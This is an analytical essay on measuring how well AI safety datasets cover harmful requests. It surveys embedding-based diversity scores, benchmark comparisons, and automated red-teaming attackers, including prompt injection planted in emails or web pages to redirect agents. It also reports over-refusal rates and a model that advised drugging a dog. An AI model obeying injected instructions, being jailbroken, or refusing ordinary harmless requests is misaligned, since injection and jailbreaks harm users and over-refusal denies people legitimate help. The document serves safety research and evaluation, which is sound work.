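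Chemists have a similar problem when they want a collection of candidate drugs to span the possible molecules. *How Much Space Has Been Explored?* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposes conditions that a good measure of coverage should meet. One is that adding an item should never lower the score. Mean pairwise distance does not meet this condition. If the first team adds an eleventh example at 0.5, its mean pairwise distance falls from 0.56 to 0.55, although its covering radius improves from 0.50 to 0.25.

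The Vendi Score can also fall when examples are added. A set of two unrelated examples scores 2, but adding eight more copies of the first lowers the score to about 1.4. The copies make the set less balanced but remove nothing from it, so a developer who wants to measure coverage and doesn't mind some repetition should not read the lower score as a loss of coverage.

Xie and colleagues preferred a measure they call #Circles, the only one they examined that met all their conditions. It is the largest number of items one can pick so that every two are farther apart than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the first team's set scores 2 and the second's scores 10. However, there is no obvious threshold for harmful requests.

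### The choice of reference set

Because the line has known ends, it is easy to see that the first team left out the middle. Changing the reference set changes the covering radius even when the examples stay the same. If the space ran from −1 to 2, the evenly spaced set would have a covering radius of 1 instead of 0.06. If harmful requests occurred only within 0.1 of each end, the clumped set would have a covering radius of 0.1.

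For harmful requests, someone has to supply the reference set, and every source has its own omissions. Published test sets cover the harms their makers listed, records of real conversations contain only what people have asked so far, and requests written by a language model reflect the patterns that model tends to produce. Choosing a reference set therefore implicitly decides what belongs in the space, a decision that is explicit in a harm taxonomy. A developer could even use the training examples as the reference set and report a covering radius of zero.

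Measures that need no reference set capture a dataset's diversity rather than its coverage. Friedman and Dieng present the Vendi Score as a measure of a set's intrinsic diversity, and contrast it with measures that define diversity "in terms of coverage of the reference". A thousand varied requests about fraud could have a high Vendi Score even if none of them concerned self-harm.

Some claims of coverage rest on a map of embeddings. *SoSBench* (2025), a set of harmful test requests from six scientific fields, uses one to argue that it has broader coverage than existing benchmarks. The map was made with t-SNE, which reduces each embedding to two numbers while trying to keep close neighbours together. t-SNE preserves larger distances poorly, so the area a dataset occupies on the map is an unreliable guide to how much it covers. The comparison also shows at most that *SoSBench* is broader than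 some other benchmarks.

To claim coverage honestly, a developer needs to specify what they measured and how. For example, they might report that 95% of the requests in a particular public collection lie within a distance of 0.3 of a training example, measured with a particular embedding model. Other people can then check that figure and argue about whether the collection was a fair choice.

### Five benchmarks on one map

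In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared five open benchmarks by pooling their requests and looking for clusters. The benchmarks were AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company GretelAI. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,635 requests from each, 8,175 in all, and removed unusually long ones.

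They tried two embedding models, two ways of reducing each embedding to two numbers, and two measures of distance. They chose MiniLM, a small and fast embedding model, with straight-line distance and UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE that keeps more of the overall arrangement. This combination had one of the highest silhouette scores, about 0.47, and ran fastest among those with similar scores.

The researchers then ran k-means on the resulting map. The silhouette score was highest with six clusters, while a second method, which looks for the point where adding clusters brings little improvement, suggested five. They chose six, partly because existing taxonomies led them to expect more. To name the clusters, they gave GPT-4 four requests from each, together with the harm categories of AEGIS 2.0. The five labels that stood out were hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal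 planning.

GretelAI's requests concentrated on privacy, and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. Training on one and testing on the other would therefore involve a considerable distribution shift, even though both are called safety benchmarks.

Bennion and colleagues go further and conclude that the space of safety benchmarks naturally forms six categories, but the evidence for this is weak. The ten evenly spaced points on the line have no clusters, yet their silhouette score is 0.56 when k-means splits them in half. Six groups on a two-dimensional map are a different case, but the comparison shows that dividing a continuous spread of points can produce a middling score. UMAP also tends to pull neighbours together, and the researchers chose their settings partly to get a high score.

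Six clusters are also coarse. The labels don't include defamation or intellectual property, which are separate categories in AILuminate. Clustering may put a harm with few examples into the nearest large group, so a cluster count can miss rare harms that a list would include.

The researchers point out that the length of the requests is another difficulty. Median length is between 55 and 136 characters in AEGIS 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but above 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, the two benchmarks whose concentrations the researchers highlight. Some of the distance between these two and the others may therefore reflect long scenarios versus short questions rather than different harms. A fairer test would compare requests of similar length, or have a model reduce each one to a sentence stating what the user wants.

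### Many wordings and few topics

Developers also use these measures as targets, and maximising a measure tends to expose its weaknesses. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined language models trained to write prompts that draw harmful answers from other models. One, RFT, was rewarded only for drawing harmful answers, while another, CALM, also aimed for variety in its words and sentences.

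Ding and colleagues measured word diversity with a version of Self-BLEU subtracted from 1, and sentence diversity with the cosine distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbours. For topic diversity they used the same distance but took the embeddings from the safety classifier Llama Guard, hoping that these would reflect the kind of harm. Against GPT-4o, the successful prompts scored as follows:

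| Attacker | Word diversity | Sentence diversity | Topic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| CALM | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.011 |
| RedTopic | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.139 |

CALM beat RFT on both of the usual measures but had about half of RFT's topic diversity. Its prompts were mostly stories about assassins, while RFT's were mostly about hackers. Stories about an assassin poisoning a cocktail in a courtroom or slipping into a dentist's office use different words and have different embeddings, but they don't add much to the range of harms. RedTopic, the researchers' own attacker, was explicitly rewarded for topic diversity and did far better on it.

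CALM had higher word and sentence diversity than RFT against all seven models in the study, but lower topic diversity against only three. These results suggest that variety in wording doesn't guarantee variety in topic. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue the same about variety measured with ordinary embeddings. They instead define diversity by type of harm and style of attack, which amounts to returning to a list of categories.

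The same thing could easily happen to a safety dataset. A developer who asks a language model for 1,000 varied requests, and rejects any that are too close to earlier ones, may get the same few crimes in 1,000 different settings.

### Distance in meaning and distance in harm

Embedding models learn different notions of similarity from their training, so the choice of model can change which dataset looks more diverse. Yang and colleagues measured random samples from two instruction collections, WizardLM and Alpaca. Alpaca had the higher mean cosine distance with LLaMA embeddings (0.605 against 0.578), but WizardLM had the higher distance with Qwen embeddings (0.211 against 0.189). Neither result is wrong, so a claim that one collection is broader should specify the embedding model.

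More seriously, similar requests can differ completely in harmfulness. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word. A general embedding model should separate them to some degree, because it was trained on text about both computing and murder, but its purpose doesn't require a large gap. The gap might be no larger than the one between two harmless questions about computers. Questions about the safe dose and the fatal dose of a medicine are harder to separate, because the drug, the vocabulary and the subject are the same.

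Being close to a training example is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond correctly. The model may refuse the question about processes because it learned to refuse the one about people. Adding more harmful examples near these questions would reduce the covering radius but could make the over-refusal worse.

Li and colleagues tested the remedy of including examples from both sides of the line between harmful and harmless requests. Half of their 2,400 examples are harmful requests, and the other half are harmless requests rewritten to look suspicious. For comparison, they trained the same LLaMA model on 2,400 harmful examples alone. That version gave harmful answers to about 2% of harmful test requests but refused 56% of harmless ones from tests designed to provoke over-refusal. With the mixed dataset, the figures were 4% and 28%. A measure of how well the harmful examples cover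 harmful requests would not have shown the drop in over-refusal, which was the larger change.

### Embeddings made for safety

Defenders of embedding measures can reply that these are faults of general-purpose embeddings, and that a better space would fix them. RedTopic's use of a safety classifier is one attempt at such a space. To check the idea, Ding and colleagues compared prompt sets with one template and many harmful topics to sets with many templates and one topic. A good topic measure should score the first kind higher.

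Ordinary sentence embeddings mostly gave lower scores to the sets with many topics (0.21 to 0.27) than to those with only one (0.26 to 0.50), which is the wrong order. Llama Guard's embeddings put them in the right order with a clear gap, giving 0.11 to 0.15 to the sets with many topics and 0.03 to 0.05 to those with one. But the two other safety classifiers in the comparison gave overlapping scores, so training a model to detect harm doesn't reliably produce embeddings that distinguish topics well.

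Although Llama Guard was successful, its embeddings probably best separate the fixed set of hazards it learned to classify. In Kong's study of child safety, versions of Llama Guard labelled requests for exam answers as safe. If a classifier's makers never considered a kind of harm, a distance based on that classifier may place examples of it among harmless requests, where a developer looking for gaps won't notice them.

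A second approach uses the internal state of a language model. Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks this state down into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as biological weapons or the legal status of media. The researchers wanted the features related to safety, so they compared how often each feature $j$ was active in a safety dataset and in ordinary instructions. If these frequencies are $p_j$ and $q_j$, the score is essentially

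$$\text{Score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} - \log\frac{q_j}{1-q_j},$$

and a feature counts as safety-related when the score is positive. A selection program then picks requests one by one, each time taking the request that adds the most new safety features per word.

Long requests activate more features, so the program picked them when it didn't divide by the number of words. Many were elaborate attacks, and the trained model became better at resisting attacks but worse at refusing plain harmful requests. When the program did divide by the number of words, it ranked requests such as a 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud highly, and put a rambling 212-word request near the bottom.

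The researchers used five methods to pick 1,200 examples from the same pool and trained a model on each selection. Averaged over six sets of test requests, the shares of harmful answers were:

| How the examples were chosen | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 13.1% |
| For the fewest safety features | 13.2% |
| By k-means on general embeddings | 12.2% |
| For the most new safety features | 10.9% |
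| For the most new safety features per word | 8.9% |

The last method did best, and its lead over general embeddings was larger than their lead over random choice. Li and colleagues suggest that k-means did worse partly because general embeddings mix safety with subject and vocabulary. They also take the poor result of the second method as support for feature coverage. That is hard to accept, because a selection designed to minimize coverage did about as well as a random one, and better on three of the six test sets. If coverage were the main cause, that selection should have done much worse. Perhaps short, pointed requests make better training examples regardless of which features they activate. Selecting short requests without regard to features would have tested this.

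Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, apply a similar idea to preference training. For each pair of replies they subtract the model's internal representation of the worse reply from that of the better one:

$$z = h(x, y^{+}) - h(x, y^{-}).$$

The result is a direction, roughly the way the pair should push the model. Two requests about different crimes may push it the same way, in which case the second adds little. The selection program selects for pairs that are strong and different from those already chosen. It does this by maximising the determinant of a similarity table, a number that shrinks towards zero when some pairs are near-copies of others.

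The researchers selected 10,000 or 30,000 pairs from a pool of 259,000. They measured robustness as 1 minus the attack success rate, averaged over four benchmarks. On LLaMA3.2-3B with 10,000 pairs, random selection scored 0.81, k-means 0.91, and the full method 0.96. A version that ranked pairs by strength and ignored their similarity also scored 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, the full method scored 0.97 and the strength-only version 0.96, so most of the benefit of spreading out the examples was gone. The smaller Gemma3-1B showed the same pattern. Spread seems to matter most when fewer pairs are selected, although even 10,000 pairs is several times the size of the datasets developers usually call small.

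Selecting for spread alone may also favour irrelevant examples, since the request farthest from all the others is often just odd. *SPARD* (2026), a defence against later training that would undo a model's safety, selects safety examples for both relevance and diversity. This worked better than selecting for relevance alone, and safety examples with low similarity scores were much less useful.

These methods suit the purpose better than general embeddings, but they still depend on a starting collection. Li and colleagues report that their 1,200 harmful examples activate 91.7% of the features that a language model had labelled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random selection of the same size. This is again the share of a list with at least one example, but here the list is 11,470 features from inside a model. Their own method of finding safety features keeps those that are more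 common in an existing safety dataset than in ordinary text. If that dataset contains nothing about election interference, features specific to elections are unlikely to qualify, and the program would then not select examples to cover them.

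## Coverage measured by red teaming

In principle, red teaming can find harms missing from both the developer's list and the existing collections, because testers attack the trained model and record what goes wrong.

The argument for measuring coverage by red teaming is that a safety dataset matters only through the behaviour of the model trained on it. Suppose a model was trained on many examples about phishing and none about election interference, yet testers can get it to write phishing emails and can't get it to help with election interference. A team that can add another 100 examples should add them for phishing, even though election examples would increase the number of categories covered.

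The attack success rate, the most familiar measure of failure, is a poor measure of coverage. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 37 attack methods against 20 models. One method succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5% of the time, and another succeeded 90.5% of the time. A developer who had tried only the first method would have thought the model nearly safe.

A high success rate is also hard to interpret, because it may come from one weakness that the attacker exploits repeatedly. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives an example from *ASPIRE* (2026), a program that tests AI agents. When the program concentrated on attacks that had already worked, its success rate was 45.5% and it found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. When it kept exploring, its success rate fell to 40.0%, but it found 81. A tester therefore has to count kinds of failure to measure coverage.

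### Grids of risk and style

One way to measure coverage is to set out a grid in advance and try to fill it. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) used a grid of ten risk categories by ten styles of asking, which makes 100 cells. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. At each step, a language model adapts a prompt from one cell to suit another, and the target model answers it. A judge model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer stays in the cell. After 2,000 steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the 100 prompts drew an unsafe answer.

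Coverage in this approach is the share of cells that contain a prompt, whether or not the prompt worked. In a side experiment on trivia questions, Samvelyan and colleagues reported that their method filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch.

A full grid can also contain few distinct failures. The program normally rejected a new prompt that was too similar to the one it came from. When the researchers removed this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, the measure of repeated phrases, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The program had reused successful prompts, barely changed, in many cells.

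*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, the 2025 work by Wang and colleagues that defines diversity by type of harm and style of attack, builds the grid into the attacker's training. Its grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. During training, the program assigns the attacker a category $c$ and a style $s$, and the attacker writes a prompt $x$. The reward, averaged over the target's answers $y$, is

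$$r(c,s,x) = p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; u(x,y).$$

The first two factors are the probabilities, according to judge models, that the attempt belongs to the assigned category and style. The third is the probability that the answer is unsafe. If the three are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is their product, 0.36. An attack that succeeds but doesn't match the assigned category and style gets a low reward, so the attacker can't score well by repeating one attack.

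This method filled 96% to 98% of the cells against three target models, compared with 40% to 66% for Rainbow Teaming. Part of that gap may come from labelling, because Samvelyan and colleagues filed each prompt under the cell it was written for, whereas Wang and colleagues had judge models decide where it belonged. Again, not every filled cell held a successful attack. Calculated from the total scores, the average unsafe probability for prompts in the filled cells was about 0.69 against Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 against Gemma-2-9B.

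The starting data, which combined the requests in Bianchi and colleagues' dataset with another public collection, filled only 11% to 13% of the grid. The score is low mainly because the grid was designed with ten of its 11 style columns for disguised requests, and the starting requests are mostly plain. Plain requests belong in only one column, which makes up 9% of the cells.

An attacker trained to satisfy a judge may learn only the judge's quirks, so Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles. The method's total scores fell by 2% to 10% but remained well above those of two other trained attackers. The new judge used the same 11 styles, so this check tested the labels but not the grid itself.

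### Sorting failures after the search

A tester can also collect the failures first and group them afterwards, which leaves room for kinds that nobody planned for. The result depends on what counts as the same kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups two failures together if the same mitigation would deal with both. A judge model applied this rule and produced 451 categories. The rule suits safety data well because developers want to know how many different fixes they need. Other tests are much coarser. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by how many of six threat categories show at least one failure.

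*ASPIRE* measures how evenly the failures are spread over types of consequence, methods and sources. For each of the three it uses the Gini–Simpson index,

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of failures in category $k$. The index is the chance that two failures picked at random belong to different categories (*ASPIRE* adds a correction for small samples). Like normalised entropy, it measures balance and can't replace a count. If 80 of 100 failures are of one kind and the other 20 are all different, the index is 0.36. If the 100 failures are split evenly between two kinds, it is 0.50, although the first search found 21 kinds.

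### The share of a taxonomy with at least one success

Damianakis and Psounis proposed a more explicit definition of coverage in November 2026. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in emails or web pages so that an AI agent treats it as instructions. Their taxonomy sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Coverage at each level is the share of categories with at least one successful attack. This is similar to counting filled categories in a harm taxonomy, but it uses successful attacks instead of training examples. They apply the formula to ways of attacking, but it would also work for kinds of harm.

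Their reason for counting techniques is that one working technique is enough to break a model. Let $R_c$ be the share of attacks in class $c$ that the model survives when the attacker does its best. If a test includes only some classes, $S$, out of the full set $C$, then

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c,$$

so the test overstates robustness whenever it omits the weakest class. As an example, they cite Google's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one kind of technique. Left to choose, the attacker had not made full use of the weakness.

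The researchers' attacker, AUTOPI, can go through the taxonomy one unit at a time or keep reworking a single starting text. They compared both versions with two earlier attack programs, PIMiner and CtH, on agent tasks with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates were measured with equal compute, but the technique counts for PIMiner and CtH come from longer runs.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques among all successes | Techniques among 98 successes |
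|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, going through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 22.9 |
| AUTOPI, reworking one text | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 20.4 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 16.5 |

The last column is the first of two safeguards. An attacker with more successes has more chances to include a rare technique, so raw counts tend to be higher for attackers that succeed more often or run longer. To correct for this, the researchers drew thousands of random samples of 98 successes from each attacker, counted the techniques in each sample and averaged the counts. AUTOPI still had the widest range, but its lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5.

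The second safeguard deals with circularity. AUTOPI generates its attacks from the taxonomy, and the score counts units of the same taxonomy, so a high score might reflect only how the attacks were made. The researchers labeled each successful text using three separate calls to a language model, withholding the attacker's identity and the intended technique, and counted a label when at least two calls agreed. They also measured spread without the taxonomy, using the Vendi Score and mean distance between embeddings, after replacing the attack's goal with placeholders so that it would not affect the result.

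The embedding check only partly supported AUTOPI's lead. With one embedding model, AUTOPI and PIMiner tied on the Vendi Score at 9.7. With another, PIMiner scored 13.9 and AUTOPI at most 11.8. AUTOPI scored higher with both models only on the harder scenarios, which a stock attack text could not break. Its large lead in techniques therefore depends partly on the taxonomy.

This definition also makes a low score ambiguous for anyone judging a safety dataset. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model, AUTOPI succeeded with only nine of the 34 techniques. The model may resist the other 25, or the attacker may not be good at them. Each attacker had only four to six successes to label, so the reported advantage of 25% to 400% in class coverage is based on five classes against four, two and one. A tester should report how many attempts each unit received as well as whether any succeeded.

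Measured coverage depends on the number of attempts, as the attack success rate does. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies prompts that produce no failure in five answers but at least one under deeper testing (150 answers in one experiment). A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of producing no failure in five answers, so a cell with no failures after five attempts is weak evidence of safety.

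### When new kinds of failure stop appearing

A tester who records the kind of each success can draw a discovery curve, which plots the number of kinds found against the number of successes. The curve is steep at first, when almost every success is of a new kind, and flattens as repeats become common. Developers may read the flat part as a sign that they have found nearly every kind.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the slope of this curve a number. If a tester has $n$ successes and $f_1$ of them are of a kind seen exactly once, the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is about

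$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This works because a success taken out of the record differs in kind from all the rest only if its kind was seen once. If 30 of 200 successes are of a kind seen once, about 15% of further successes should be of a new kind. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which applies the method to the meanings of a model's answers, gives the complement, $1 - f_1/n$, under its usual name of "sample coverage", which is 85% in this example.

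Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate while breaking German naval ciphers in the Second World War. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains how software testers now use it. They feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and, if none reveals a vulnerability, estimate the chance that the next one will.

The guarantee on the estimate is loose for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound under which, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

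$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 200 successes and 95% confidence, this margin is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee places the true figure only between zero and 51%. Typical errors are much smaller. In a simulation in the University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, a program drew five samples of 100 random numbers from 1 to 1,000. Each sample contained between 9% and 10% of the possible numbers, and the estimates of this share ranged from 4% to 16%.

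Estimating how many kinds of failure exist in total is much harder. Dividing the number of kinds seen by the sample coverage gives one estimate, but this assumes that all kinds are equally common. The simulation met that assumption, yet its five estimates ranged from 575 to 2,450 when the true total was 1,000. A developer can reasonably report how often new kinds are turning up, but should be reluctant to say how many remain.

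*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* applies this idea to testing AI systems before release. It calculates an upper bound on the chance of a kind of failure not seen before. Unlike an ordinary confidence limit, the bound remains valid when testers check it as they go and stop whenever they like. In the paper's experiments, the bound held more than 95% of the time, as intended, including when a single test session contained several kinds of failure.

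Any such figure depends on how finely the failures are sorted. Before producing the 451 categories, the researchers had sorted the material into eight coarse clusters. If they had counted those clusters as the kinds, each would soon have contained several failures, and the estimated chance of a new kind would have been close to zero. The 15% in the example is also a share of successes, weighted by how often this tester's methods produce each kind. It does not account for severity, so a grave failure that the tester would meet once in 10,000 successes hardly affects it.

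The estimate also applies only to one tester attacking one model. Samvelyan and colleagues tried prompts they had found for one model on other models. On average, about half worked, but prompts found for Vicuna 7B worked on Mistral 7B 93% of the time, while prompts found for Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2-chat 7B 1% of the time. A flat curve for last year's model is therefore weak evidence about this year's model.

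### Attackers that narrow and models that broaden

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the tester keeps searching in the same way, which an attacker that learns does not do. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender together for 12 rounds. The attacker received a reward only for success, and the defender trained on the attacks that had worked. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attempts for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava measured the average embedding distance between the attempts for request $b$, written $d_b$, and compared it with that of the untrained attacker:

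$$\text{diversity retained after } u \text{ updates} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

Over three runs, the spread of the attacker's attempts fell to 63%, 61% and 63% of its original value. The share of requests for which its first attempt worked against the original defender rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. The attempts also grew longer, and longer texts tend to have embeddings that lie closer together. Among attempts of similar length, the spread fell to 68–72% of its original value, so length explains some of the loss but probably not most of it.

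The attacker's strategies also changed during training. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven families of strategy, and one family grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late in training. The runs differed more on this measure than in embedding distance. By the end, a single family made up 79% of successes in the first run and 32% in the third, although both runs had kept 63% of their spread.

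The experiment used one pair of models and one set of requests, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results. It also didn't test an attacker against a fixed defender, so it can't show whether training the two together caused the narrowing. Still, an earlier study had reported the same effect, and rewarding an attacker only for success favors repeating what works.

The discovery curve becomes less reliable when the attacker narrows. An attacker that repeats itself produces fewer kinds seen only once, so the Good–Turing estimate falls even if the model is no safer. In Tava's runs, the attacker was near its narrowest when it succeeded most, so a developer watching only the curve might have stopped looking then. Freezing the attacker while collecting the sample would at least make the estimate valid for that version of the attacker.

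The range of harmful output may be growing even as attackers try a narrower range of attacks. *HarmProfile* collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models and examined their content. It combined measures of how varied the outputs were in wording, meaning and topic. For the topic measure, a program grouped the outputs into topics, and each model's score was the share of those topics that its outputs covered. The researchers also merged the topics into 131 broader themes.

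More capable models produced more varied harmful output. The correlation between diversity and a public ranking of general ability was 0.55 ($p = 0.018$), so ability accounts for about 30% of the variation. Harmfulness rose less clearly with ability (0.35, $p = 0.149$). The researchers suggest that safety training weakens the worst content more than it narrows the range of topics. That may be right, but there are too few models to distinguish a correlation of 0.55 from one of 0.35.

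Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. The procedure told models not to repeat earlier topics and reminded them when they did, and more capable models are better at following instructions. Even so, the finding matters for safety datasets, because one built from a weaker model's failures would contain no examples of harmful output that only a stronger model can produce.

### Shared blind spots

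Testers find what they think to look for, and automated testers often get their ideas from the same places. In Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues expanded Llama Guard's risk categories and used Llama Guard as one of their two measures of success. Wang and colleagues took all their categories from a later version of Llama Guard, used that version to decide which answers were unsafe, and took most of their attack styles from Rainbow Teaming. If Llama Guard is as lenient about answers that help pupils cheat as it was about such requests in Kong's study, an attacker trained on its judgments would get no reward for finding those answers.

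In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research suggesting that testers' backgrounds influence the risks they find, and note that grids fixed in advance leave out who is asking. They have a language model rewrite prompts from the point of view of a described person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. This raised success rates while keeping the prompts varied. They also found that the tool's suggestions encouraged 11 practitioners to explore directions they would not have thought of alone.

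Deng and colleagues acknowledge that simulated people only approximate real ones. A model's portrayal of a yoga instructor is based on what others have written about yoga instructors. The success rates and distances between prompts also don't show whether using personas exposed new kinds of harm or new ways to elicit familiar ones.

Several testers with different methods can cover more techniques than any one of them. In the comparison by Damianakis and Psounis, the three attackers compared with AUTOPI together succeeded with 28 of the 34 techniques in the taxonomy, though none succeeded with more than 22 alone. AUTOPI succeeded with the other six, so the four together covered the whole taxonomy. Pooling their results cannot reveal techniques missing from the taxonomy. To find those, the attackers would have needed different lists of techniques as well as different methods.

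### Fixing what the testers found

Developers usually add the failures they find to the training data, so the data gradually comes to match what their tester finds. Samvelyan and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of training on Llama 2-chat 7B. They filled 15 grids with prompts that worked against the model, wrote refusals for the 1,200 prompts in 12 of the grids, and trained the model on these. The success rate of the 300 prompts in the other three grids fell from 92% to 0.3%.

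Then they ran the search again on the retrained model, and 39% of the new prompts worked. The 300 test prompts had come from the same search as the training prompts, which targeted the old model's weaknesses, while the new search targeted those that remained. A developer who reported only the 0.3% would have been reporting how well the model resisted the kinds of prompts the first search found.

Still, 39% is much better than 92%, and a developer can run more rounds, which Samvelyan and colleagues expected to bring further improvement. The retrained model also resisted a different attack program, whose success rate fell from 14% to zero, so the benefit extended beyond the attacks that one search found. But if the attacker learns too, the range of its attacks may narrow, as happened with Tava's, and each round would then supply less varied examples than the one before.

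It is sensible to keep one tester's findings out of the training data and use them only as a check, although experiments are needed to show how well training on one attacker's findings protects against another's. Once the developer trains on the reserved findings to fix the failures, the next check needs a new tester.

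## The case that about a thousand good examples are enough

The case for small datasets assumes that a pretrained model can already recognise most harmful requests, so the developer only has to show it how to respond. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of burglary, poisoning and fraud, along with laws, news reports and advice columns that treat them as wrong. If this is right, the dataset doesn't need an example close to every possible harm. A developer who keeps adding red-teaming failures to the training data assumes instead that the model lacks something each new example supplies.

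### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this idea its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment, the later training in how to behave, teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

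"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by training a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 50 came from a collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the other 200. Human judges compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models, and rated them at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

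Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but when a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food, it recommended a drug and explained how to give it. With ten prompts, a score of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the test is weak evidence of how well 13 examples can teach a model to handle malicious requests. The pattern of failures is more informative than the score, because the model was more likely to fail when the user left the malice implicit. In those cases, knowing how to refuse politely is little use unless the model first recognises that the request is harmful.

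Zhou and colleagues also found evidence that variety matters. In a second set of experiments with a smaller model, 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where the questions vary, gave better results than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every question begins "how to", though the researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways too. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold brought no improvement. When they added 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples, which had included none, the share of excellent replies in live chats rose from 45% to 76%.

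A small number of examples can evidently bring out a behaviour, but only if the dataset includes that behaviour. Whether a small safety dataset is enough therefore depends largely on how many distinct behaviours safety requires. Declining to write a phishing email and declining to write a ransom note may be the same behaviour, while replying well to a suicidal message is surely a different one.

Later work has made the hypothesis narrower and more precise. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a Llama-3 8B model trained on the LIMA examples with versions trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school mathematics. The task-specific versions did much better on objective tests, but an AI judge preferred the style of the LIMA version even in mathematics, where many of its answers were wrong. Preference tests like those in LIMA may therefore reward style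 more than ability. Spotting the plan to drug a dog depends more on ability than does refusing an open request for burglary tips, which is closer to a matter of style.

It is also unclear what makes an example good. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues picked the 1,000 examples with the longest replies from standard collections. Two AI judges consistently rated models trained on these examples above models trained on carefully curated sets, including LIMA's.

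*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces style with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance on a task. When the program can use a pretrained model, a few kilobytes can be enough for strong results in mathematics, translation and following instructions. But when the researchers compared checkpoints from different stages of training, strong performance often took megabytes or even gigabytes after pretraining alone, and less than a kilobyte after post-training. On this account, post-training matters because it makes abilities easy to reach. The three tasks did not include safety.

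### Signs that the knowledge is already there

For safety, the most direct evidence comes from models that respond unsafely to an instruction but safely when it is reworded as a question. Bianchi and colleagues trained a model on general instructions with no safety examples, then gave it hateful or controversial claims in both forms. The model often complied when told to write a justification of a claim, but when asked "Do you think that" the claim was true, it generally gave a safe answer, often a plain no. The model could evidently classify the claims as objectionable, even though it wrote justifications for them.

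*R1-ACT* (2025) reports the same gap in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It concludes that these models have enough safety knowledge but fail to use it while working on a task. Telling a model to decide, before responding, whether a request was harmful made it safer than a model trained on SafeChain, a safety dataset of 40,000 examples.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, put five safety rules and some general rules about being helpful in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, gave safe answers to 60% of plain harmful requests without the rules and to nearly 100% with them. On disguised requests, the figure rose from 22% to 84%. The researchers hadn't trained the model on any safety examples, so the improvement must have come from knowledge it already had.

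### A few hundred safety examples among 20,000 others

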